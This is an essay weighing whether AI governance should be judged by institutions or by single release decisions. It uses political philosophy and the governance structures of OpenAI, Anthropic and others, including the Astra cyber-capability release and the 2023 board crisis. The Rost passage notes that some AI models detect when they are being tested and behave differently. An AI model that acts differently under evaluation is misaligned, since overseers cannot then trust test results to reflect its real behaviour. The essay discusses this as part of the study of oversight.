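# Should AI governance be judged by its institutions or by its individual decisions?

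## Two levels of judgement and how a model release is decided

AI governance is the set of rules, offices and practices through which companies and governments control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on a small number of choices made by the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each time one of them finishes a model, somebody has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. Critics of such a decision tend to conflate two complaints, that the decision was bad and that the people who made it should not have had the power to make it, or not without somebody able to stop them. Political philosophers have argued for decades over how far these complaints are independent, mostly with courts, legislatures and tax systems in mind, and the same dispute now arises over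 AI companies.

OpenAI faced such a choice in the late summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out after early tests that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI released it that month with extra safeguards.

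Judging whether that decision was right means weighing what security teams gain from a tool that finds flaws before criminals do against what criminals gain if they get round the safeguards. The evidence is in test results, the safeguards' record and what rival models could already do. That evidence doesn't show who was entitled to take the risk on behalf of everyone whose bank or hospital runs software with undiscovered flaws, which depends on charters, contracts and statutes. The outside testers whom OpenAI promised to consult could inform the decision, but an invitation to test doesn't give them the power to block a release.

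The two inquiries can also give different answers about the same few weeks. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the critical level, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached that level. It also committed to halting development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached the critical level before OpenAI updated the framework, and the company set out its safeguards in the September post instead. Even if those safeguards were excellent, a critic can still object that a company that writes its own rules, interprets them and is late in revising them is poorly placed to make the final decision under them.

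### The terms

A release decision is a choice to make an AI model available, to whom, when and with what safeguards, or to withhold it. Withholding counts because a company that keeps a model back, or gives it only to a few security firms, also decides who gets the benefits. The governance regime is the set of standing rules, offices and powers, inside and outside a company, through which people make and check these decisions. It includes a chief executive's authority, a safety committee's veto, a published safety policy and the statutes that bind the company. The regime existed before Astra and will also apply to the next model.

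Institutional assessment means judging a regime by who holds power, by what right, under what rules and to whom they answer. Decision assessment means judging a single choice by its reasons, its risks and benefits, and its effects on people's rights. A bad outcome does not by itself make a decision wrong, because a sensible risk can turn out badly, but repeated bad outcomes are a reason to doubt that the risks were sensible.

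The two standards that matter most in judging a regime are justice and legitimacy, and people often use the words interchangeably. An arrangement is just if it gives people what they are owed, including a fair share of the benefits, the risks and the say in decisions. A regime could prevent every disaster and still be unjust if, for instance, countries that bear much of the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks had no voice in release decisions and got the defensive tools last. A body is legitimate if it has the right to make the kind of decision it makes, even if it sometimes uses that right badly. A jury that convicts an innocent defendant after a fair trial has made a terrible mistake, but it still had the right to give the verdict. A neighbour has no right to lock a thief in a cellar, even if he has correctly worked out who the thief is.

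If the jury's verdict binds people who think it is mistaken, they have a reason to accept it that depends on who made the decision and how, regardless of what was decided. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. One of the main disputes about AI releases is how strong such reasons are and whether a private company's decisions can ever provide them.

Perceived legitimacy is distinct from legitimacy. It is the extent to which people believe that a body has the right to decide, and surveys and experiments can measure it. A company with a popular product may have high perceived legitimacy without having that right, and the public may have very little trust in a properly constituted regulator that does have it. A poll in which most people say they trust OpenAI is therefore evidence about perceived legitimacy, and at best indirect evidence about legitimacy.

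### Three meanings of "individual"

The choice between judging governance by its institutions and by its individual decisions is a choice between judging the regime that will produce the next ten releases and judging a single release. But "individual" can easily be taken in two other senses.

The word "individual" can refer to a person. People hold strong views about the judgement of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Those views do not settle whether a chief executive should have the final word on a dangerous model, because a successor would have the same authority but not necessarily the same judgement. "Individual" can also refer to one company among several. OpenAI might have an exemplary board while nobody governs the combined effect of five companies releasing models in quick succession. A company with weak internal checks might also have a regulator strict enough to make up for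 them. Because a company is itself an institution, studying OpenAI's board is an institutional assessment of an individual company.

Shifting the question in these ways produces bad arguments. Suppose somebody complains that OpenAI's chief executive has too much power, and gets the reply that Astra's release went fine. That reply defends a single decision, when the complaint was about the power of the office. If the reply is instead that other companies are worse, that may be a good reason to prefer OpenAI as a supplier, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the whole industry lacks accountability.

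### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It addresses severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" when it creates a new kind of route.

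Before OpenAI deploys a model, staff run automated tests on it and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, uses this report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, the protections against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the estimated remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different ones.

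The group only recommends. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the participation of the group, which OpenAI states "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". He appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Advisers he appointed may still give him good advice, but a dependable check on him has to come from outside the group.

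Independent oversight of OpenAI's model releases is supposed to come from the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers allow them to intervene, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a model before its release.

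The committee's powers look stronger in the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected. He agreed not to, in reliance on a list of undertakings dated October 27, 2025. These bear most directly on releases:

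- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares (paragraph 2).
- On safety and security, the company's board must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests (paragraph 8).
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract is to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions (paragraph 9).
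- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all the company's board meetings (paragraph 10).
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release (paragraph 11).
- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve on the nonprofit's board alone (paragraph 14).
- The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and at least 21 days before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission (paragraphs 11 and 19).

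Paragraph 11 matters most here because it prevents the chief executive from answering the committee just by saying that the model passed under the Preparedness Framework. The memorandum also has some force, since a San Francisco court hears disputes under it and neither party can end it alone. But the parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, so a member of the public who thinks the committee is neglecting its duties has no obvious place to complain.

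Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept to these terms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, quotes Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, who points out that companies of this sort need not publish much about how they govern themselves. She also worries that directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards may find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

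Staffing is also uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report were correct, OpenAI could leave its written procedure unchanged while doing less of the work behind it.

The written procedure is due for replacement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and considered the original, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. No new version appears to have come out by mid-November. The September post on Astra links to the April 2025 edition. On September 29 the company issued guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns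 from rewards, but these do not cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes its protections from research through to external deployment. A day later, Stokel-Walker was still describing the decision-making chain from the 2025 framework.

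Practice has changed in the meantime. eWeek reports that under the August changes, a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. Such a rule is part of the governance regime whether or not it appears in the framework. But outsiders can hold a company to its rules only if they know the current ones.

OpenAI also wrote a parallel document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document is separate from the promised revision. It sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than the Preparedness Framework, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform that justification. OpenAI says it will keep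 using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

### Who decides at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became publicly traded on November 19, 2026. It too is a public benefit corporation, and it is controlled through two shares.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The founders helped choose the initial trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character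 of those individuals".

The other share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. A majority of the seven decides how those votes are cast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four of them can therefore outvote the public, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* estimates that each founder will also personally hold 1.6% of total voting power after the listing, which would bring the seven to about 61% if they all voted the same way.

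Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some ordinary requirements, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive Dario Amodei, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

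Stokel-Walker reads the prospectus as unclear about who can stop a release, and Frazier had seen no explicit mandate that such a decision go to the board. Under Delaware corporate law, a board directs a company's business unless its charter provides otherwise, so Anthropic's directors could presumably order the chief executive to hold a model back, but someone would have to bring the matter to them first. The trust can replace directors who handle releases badly, but that is a slow remedy when a release is days away. Both special shares give their holders power over the people who decide, whereas OpenAI's committee has, at least on paper, power over the release decision itself.

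Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that as of August 2025 the policy included capability thresholds, security for model weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) and safeguards on deployment. Such provisions determine when a safeguard is required. Who may approve a release, and who may overrule that approval, are separate questions.

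Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. Both Alphabet and Meta are conventional for-profit corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Neither has a nonprofit or a mission trust with power to appoint its board, so outside influence on a release has to come through ordinary directors, shareholder votes and the law. Shareholder votes may have little effect. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist investors who raised children's safety at annual meetings for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Yet both companies have published safety frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in theirs as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The four companies differ more clearly in who oversees the decision-maker than in whether they have thresholds.

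### Where the two judgements come apart

A company's regime can be sound or unsound, and any one of its decisions can be right or wrong. That gives four combinations, each illustrated by an invented example.

| | The decision is right | The decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The regime is sound** | An independent panel with power to block releases studies outside tests, finds that the safeguards hold, and approves the model. | The same panel, honest and diligent, reads an ambiguous test result too generously and approves a model it should have held back. |
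| **The regime is unsound** | A founder who answers to nobody keeps back a model that would have helped amateurs make poisons. | The same founder, keen to beat a rival, releases the model over his testers' objections. |

A panel that decides correctly and a founder who decides wrongly are both easy to judge. It is harder to judge a diligent panel that makes a mistake. The people who suffer from it have a grievance, but it is unclear whether they may object to the panel's authority or only to its reading of one test. A founder who rightly withholds the model makes his neighbours safer, but their safety depends on his choice, and it is unclear whether that leaves them anything to object to.

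Each judgement is also evidence for the other. If the panel made the same generous misreading five times, observers would start to doubt its independence or competence, and so the soundness of the regime. If the founder got five releases right in a row, some would say he had earned his power and others that everyone had been lucky. Which of these inferences are fair depends on what one thinks a regime is for.

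There are three main positions on whether AI governance should be judged by its institutions or by its individual decisions. On the institutional view, a regime must meet separate standards, such as distributing power fairly and having someone who can hold the powerful to account, and good releases can't satisfy those standards, however many there are. On the case-by-case view, only the effects of each release on people matter morally, so boards and regulators are worth having only to the extent that they make releases better. On the single-standard view, the same moral principles apply to a law, a board's constitution and a decision to release a model, so there are no separate principles of justice for institutions.

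## The case for judging institutions by their own standards

The institutional view starts from the claim that justifying a rule or an office is different from justifying what somebody does under it. John Rawls gave this claim its classic form in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), where he was answering an old complaint against utilitarianism, the theory that the right thing to do is whatever does the most good overall. According to the complaint, a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if everyone believed him guilty and his death deterred enough crime.

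### Practices and the acts within them

Rawls imagines a boy who asks his father why a man called J went to jail yesterday. The father replies that J robbed a bank, and that a court tried him and found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. He justifies jailing J by what J did, which is the kind of reason a judge can give, and justifies having jails by their future effects, which is a legislator's kind of reason. A judge can't use the city's need for an example as a reason to jail J, and J's guilt doesn't show that a city ought to have jails.

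Rawls calls punishment a practice, meaning an activity whose rules define offices, roles, moves and penalties. He answers the hanging example by asking who would do the hanging, and by what authority. He invents an institution called "telishment", under which senior judges, after consulting the chief of police and others, may frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would serve society. Under this institution, nobody could tell whether the officials had stayed within their authority, and little would stop them from telishing anyone they liked. Citizens would no longer know whether a convict was guilty, or whether they might be next. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to reject the practice, even if a single hanging looks worthwhile when considered alone.

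Suppose, similarly, that an AI company let its chief executive set aside its published safety thresholds whenever he believed a release would do more good than harm. Any one use of this power might be sensible. But outsiders couldn't distinguish a model that had passed from one he had exempted, and they would soon trust the company's assurances about both less. OpenAI allows its chief executive to decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. This provision is much milder, since it deceives nobody and the board can still reverse him, but Rawls's questions about checks and authority still apply to it.

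Rawls also distinguishes two ways of understanding a rule. On the summary conception, a rule condenses past decisions, and anyone may depart from it when a new case looks different. On the practice conception, the rule defines the activity, so a man who promises to repay a loan and then asks on the due date whether repayment would do the most good has not understood promising. A developer's frontier safety framework could be a rule of either sort. If its thresholds only summarise the company's current judgement, the company can revise them just as a model is about to cross one, which it couldn't do if they were a promise to the public. OpenAI's framework contains some of each, since the revision due before any model became critical was only an expectation, while the halt to development was a commitment.

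In his 1955 argument, Rawls shows that a regime and a decision are separate objects of judgement, and that reasons which suit one may not suit the other. But he applies a utilitarian standard to the practice, so someone who cares only about effects can accept everything he says. This limit matters for the dispute over AI, because it takes a further argument to show that regimes have to satisfy principles of their own.

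### The basic structure

Rawls supplied that argument in his later work. He held that the first subject of justice is the basic structure of society, meaning the way its main institutions (such as the constitution, property law, markets and the family) fit together and distribute rights, opportunities and income. One reason is that this structure shapes what people can expect from life, and even what they come to want, before they have made any choice that anyone could hold them responsible for.

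His other reason concerns the background conditions for agreements. A wage agreement is fair only if neither side is desperate and neither controls all the alternatives. But thousands of agreements, each fair when made, can gradually concentrate wealth and bargaining power until new agreements are no longer free in the way the earlier ones were. The parties to an agreement can't foresee what it will contribute to the total, and a rule requiring them to try would be too complicated to follow. Rawls therefore proposed a division of labour in which institutions such as taxation and inheritance law keep the background conditions fair, so that individuals can pursue their own ends under simpler rules.

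Competition among AI laboratories is a background condition of this kind. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023 and now directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the launch of ChatGPT put many companies under pressure, including Google, and that they skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product quickly. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said that all the leading laboratories say they want to build the technology properly, but that it is unclear whether the public can trust them to do so with a competitor "breathing down their neck". Toner is a critic of the industry and doesn't say how many procedures were skipped. But if she is right, a laboratory that spends another month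 on testing loses customers to one that doesn't. A rule binding all the laboratories could change that, but a single laboratory can't change it by making wiser decisions about its own models.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge distinguishes interactional principles, which apply directly to the conduct of people and organisations, from institutional principles, which apply to the shared rules they act under and make those who uphold the rules responsible for them. He gives the example of a right not to be enslaved. As an interactional principle, it forbids each person to enslave another, so someone who owns no slaves has complied with it. As an institutional principle, it forbids a legal order that permits slavery, so a person who helps to sustain that order shares in the wrong unless he makes a reasonable effort to reform it or to protect its victims.

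An interactional principle for AI would forbid a company to release a model that teaches amateurs to make poisons. An institutional principle would forbid arrangements that let the company in the greatest hurry decide whether to release such a model. The institutional principle applies to more people. A laboratory that never released anything dangerous but lobbied against any outside check on the industry would satisfy the interactional principle and violate the institutional one. It is far less clear how much responsibility an ordinary voter or shareholder has for the rules. Other philosophers, notably G. A. Cohen and Liam Murphy, deny that institutions need principles of their own.

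### What power is for, how it is used and who has it

Rawls and Pogge had whole societies in mind, but Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI and political power, offers questions that apply to any relationship of power, including a company's power over the people its products affect. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) asks what power is used to do, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which applies these questions to automated decisions, illustrates the last one with the example of Magistrate Smith, who is entitled to set the conditions of a defendant's bail when Joe is not. The quality of the conditions can't explain this difference, since Joe might have chosen better ones.

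The "how" question covers matters such as notice, consistency, transparency and a chance to contest the result. A founder who answers to nobody and withholds a model that could help people make poison does well on the "what" question. He may do badly on the "how" question if he consulted no one and gave no reasons, and the "who" question remains open. Separating the three questions shows how someone can welcome a decision and still object to how it was made.

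Lazar thinks the "how" and "who" questions are especially demanding when somebody governs rather than merely has influence. In his view, the authority to govern has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. This is a strict condition, and he says he can't defend the whole scheme at length in the lecture. No AI company's board comes close to meeting the condition, though a board acting within limits set by an elected legislature might borrow some of the legislature's authority. The main objection to the institutional view depends on whether a company that releases a model is governing anybody.

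### The OpenAI board crisis

The question of who decides is also partly factual. A charter shows who has the right to decide, but people may obey someone else. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their authority to fire Sam Altman as chief executive, but agreed to reinstate him within days after most employees threatened to leave.

At that time a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Toner said in an interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that the board existed explicitly to put the company's public mission ahead of profits and investors' interests. On November 17 the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered both men jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow them to Microsoft,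 according to Krone's *Fired, Then Celebrated*. On November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him left.

The board still had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it controlled a legal entity whose value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave within days. Mira Murati, whom the board made interim chief executive, started working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. If so, the directors could not have enforced their decision without destroying the company they were supposed to oversee.

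The directors also lacked information. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's account that they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner told SRF that the board did not get what it needed to do its job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. Directors who learn of a release from social media can't stop it, even if the bylaws allow them to.

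These events can be read more favourably to Altman. An independent review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, and concluded that his conduct did not necessarily warrant removal. One may think that the directors made a bad decision, explained it even worse, and met a healthy check from their own employees. But that is a judgement of their decision, and on either reading the board's power to dismiss the chief executive did not give it control over him when it mattered.

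One company's crisis can't establish that boards always lose, but a partly similar crisis has since happened at Nvidia, the chip maker. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on November 12, 2026 amid a scandal, and the chairman said Huang would not return. Employees, investors and prominent supporters called for him back, and the board soon reinstated him unanimously. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* compares the damage to the board's credibility with what happened at OpenAI. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia's directors said they had received new information from the government.

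OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may find its new power to halt a release easier to use than the old board's power to fire the chief executive, because delaying a model doesn't force hundreds of employees to choose between the company and its leader. But the committee still relies on staff to report test results and carry out its orders, so we can't tell from the memorandum granting the power alone how much of a check the committee is.

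### Trusting a person or trusting a structure

Toner returned to the subject in November 2026 on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again. Asked whether he was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, but that we are in trouble if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She therefore argues for different structures that involve more people and more perspectives.

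Toner's argument would hold even if Altman had the best intentions. He could still misread a test result or retire, and outsiders have no dependable way of checking his intentions. The argument also doesn't require believing that disaster is close. In the same interview, Toner criticised parts of the AI safety community for calling some capabilities too dangerous to spread, and thought they underrated society's ability to adapt.

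Altman also says he dislikes concentrated power, but he favours a different remedy. In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he argues that the world is much better off with several competing AI projects that take somewhat different approaches. Competition limits what one executive can do to his customers, because they can go elsewhere. It does less for people harmed when somebody misuses a model, because that danger comes from the least careful laboratory, however careful the others are. Toner also blames competitive pressure for the skipped safety procedures.

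Some AI ethicists have moved in Toner's direction. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) observe that companies, governments and NGOs have adopted a huge number of non-binding ethical codes, apparently without much improvement in how AI organisations behave. They recommend prioritising the design of organisations' decision-making over getting individual practitioners to internalise ethical principles. They also think binding law is necessary, both to give organisations a motive to comply and to help settle what vague principles such as fairness or transparency require in practice.

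Wang and Blok (2025) argue in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough* that when ethicists concentrate on individual AI products, they can leave hidden and long-term harms with deeper structural causes unaddressed. They want ethicists to analyse both the product and the structures around it.

This work supports a more modest claim than Rawls's or Pogge's. If ethical codes fall short because they don't change behaviour, then institutions are valuable for changing it, and someone who judges everything by its effects can agree. Lazar's "who" question is different, since a regime could produce excellent behaviour and still leave it unanswered.

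### A standard short of justice

If regimes need their own assessment, they need a standard to be assessed against. Full justice is too much to ask, at least to begin with. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed a less demanding standard for institutions that exercise considerable power without being governments, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council.

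In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", Buchanan and Keohane define an institution with the right to rule as one that is morally justified in making rules and attaching costs to breaking them. The people subject to those rules also have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on what a particular rule says. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring such an institution to be just. People disagree so much about what justice requires that they could not unite behind any institution if it had to be just. Progress towards justice also needs working institutions, so withdrawing support from every unjust one would be self-defeating. On their account, calling an institution legitimate but flawed means that critics should try to reform it instead of rejecting it outright.

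A nation that stays outside the World Trade Organization pays heavily for it, which is one reason why Buchanan and Keohane don't think that the consent of states can establish legitimacy on its own. Many states are also undemocratic and abuse their citizens' rights, so their consent carries little moral weight. Their standard does require the continuing consent of democratic states, and then adds substantive tests and demands about information:

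- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, such as violating the most basic and least disputed human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people would not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not diverge badly and repeatedly from its own stated procedures and goals.
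- **Accountability and transparency.** Outsiders must be able to get and assess the information they need to apply the other tests, and to contest the terms on which the institution is accountable as well as its performance under them.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three substantive tests as considerations that count towards legitimacy. An institution that narrowly fails one doesn't automatically lose legitimacy, and one that satisfies more of them, more fully, has a stronger claim to it. The demands about information are special because if an institution hides its conduct, nobody can tell whether it passes the other tests.

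The standard was made for institutions that states create, and an AI company isn't one. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which suggests that it can apply somewhat beyond its original setting. Applying it to a company goes further still, and the result is best read as showing where the company's claim to decide is weak.

### The standard applied to OpenAI

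OpenAI is a good test case because a lawsuit, a state investigation and a public boardroom fight have exposed more of its governance than most companies reveal. The California attorney general's decision in 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring is the closest thing to the consent of a democratic state. He is elected, and he obtained real concessions. But only Californians elect him, and he was acting as supervisor of charitable assets. People elsewhere who would bear the consequences of a bad release had no comparable representative in the negotiation.

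OpenAI probably meets the low standard of minimal moral acceptability, if the test is whether the company knowingly persists in violating basic rights. It is harder to say whether exposing people to a small chance of catastrophe without asking them already violates their rights. More evidence about OpenAI wouldn't resolve that question, because the dispute is philosophical. Evidence could show whether the company has known about serious harm from its products and carried on regardless, but much of it would be in internal records.

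Comparative benefit requires that OpenAI's arrangement of an advisory group, a chief executive and an oversight committee make better release decisions than the available alternatives, such as a licence from a public agency. Millions of people find ChatGPT useful, but that doesn't show whether the arrangement meets this standard. OpenAI has held models back at some commercial cost, so the arrangement can refuse a release. In September 2026 the company delayed its newest model over safety concerns, and Toner called this a good decision in the WBOI interview. But nobody outside the company can say whether a regulator would have refused sooner, or would have blocked useful models along with dangerous ones.

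The evidence on institutional integrity is more troubling. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports a deposition that Murati gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. If her account is accurate, an executive tried to get around the kind of procedure meant to constrain executives. However, this is one person's sworn account of a private conversation, and the test is whether there is a pattern. The late revision of the Preparedness Framework and the disputed report about the preparedness team might be part of one, or they might be unrelated lapses in a company that was growing very fast.

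The regime looks weakest on accountability and transparency. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, complained about the law firm's review that cleared Altman to stay. They say OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or share the report inside or outside the company. OpenAI had also used contracts that stopped former employees from criticising it. Altman said he had not known about these clauses, and the company began removing them from past contracts. Such clauses are particularly damaging under this standard because former employees are among the few outsiders who know enough to say whether a company follows its own rules.

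The memorandum with California helps by giving one outside official some information and a means of enforcement. But he and OpenAI negotiated the terms, and no one else has a say in them. Toner's proposals, as she described them to SRF, would address part of this gap. She wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

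Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds a reason to doubt that disclosure will always be enough. He compares six forms of AI governance, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading laboratories, on criteria that include legitimacy and accountability. A company can disclose how a simple sentencing tool works, and a trained reviewer can check it. Some recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so outsiders could not learn from published test results how those models behave in use. Rost assigned all the ratings himself and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses. He can't separate the effect of more capable models from that of weaker institutions, because the most capable models in his sample are under voluntary rules.

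### Does a company need a right to release a product?

The most serious objection to this argument is that a company isn't a government. A bakery needs no democratic mandate to sell bread. If the bread is bad, customers can buy it elsewhere, and if it poisons them, they can sue. Rawls treated firms, along with churches and universities, as associations within the basic structure of society. They have to obey just laws, but his principles of justice don't apply directly to how they run themselves. On this view, asking by what right OpenAI sells a model misunderstands what a company is, and the proper question is whether the model is safe and lawful.

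The objection is especially strong against using Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which concerns the right to rule, because a release is not an order to anyone. OpenAI does make rules for its users, who have agreed to them, and it decides who may have which capabilities. But it gives no instructions to a hospital that has never dealt with it.

Defenders of the institutional view reply that the hospital is worse off than the customer, because it bears the risk of an attack on its software without having made any choice. The customer can weigh a model's benefits against its dangers and decline to buy it. By OpenAI's own account, the possible harm is also far greater than a bakery's, since the company's framework deals with risks of thousands of deaths. When a company decides how much of such a risk is acceptable, everyone else has to live with its decision much as they live with a law.

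Imposing risk on people without their consent does not by itself show that an institution needs a democratic mandate. Drivers, chemical plants and airlines all endanger people who never agreed to it, yet hardly anybody thinks an airline's board should be democratically elected. Society accepts the risk because public bodies decide how much of it is tolerable and can ground the aircraft. The airline then needs no special right of its own to impose the risk, because it operates under a limit that somebody else had the right to set.

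This answer to the objection also narrows the institutional view. It means that somebody with a better claim than the seller has to decide how much danger third parties must bear, and that the claim of whoever now decides is open to scrutiny. It doesn't support the idea that AI companies must be run like parliaments. Toner told SRF that hardly anyone now controls these companies and that they have great freedom to decide what to do. To the extent that she is right, the companies themselves are deciding how much danger third parties must bear, and the comparison with the bakery fails. The comparison improves as outside regulation gets stronger, or if the danger to third parties turns out to be small. Many AI models pose little risk to anyone but their users, and for those models an ordinary seller's right to sell is enough.

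## The case for judging each release on its merits

Suppose a criminal gang uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the staff can't open her records. The release contributed to her death, and it would have done so whether a lone founder or an elected parliament had approved it. Defenders of the case-by-case view start from this thought. They can grant that some public body has a better claim than the developer to decide how much danger third parties must bear. But if that body allows too much danger, it still wrongs the people who bear it.

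### Imposing risk without consent

Most dangerous releases will probably never kill anyone, so defenders of this view have to explain why it is wrong to expose people to a mere chance of harm. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave an explanation in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Whoever creates a risk therefore has to justify it, and the person exposed doesn't have to prove that it is excessive.

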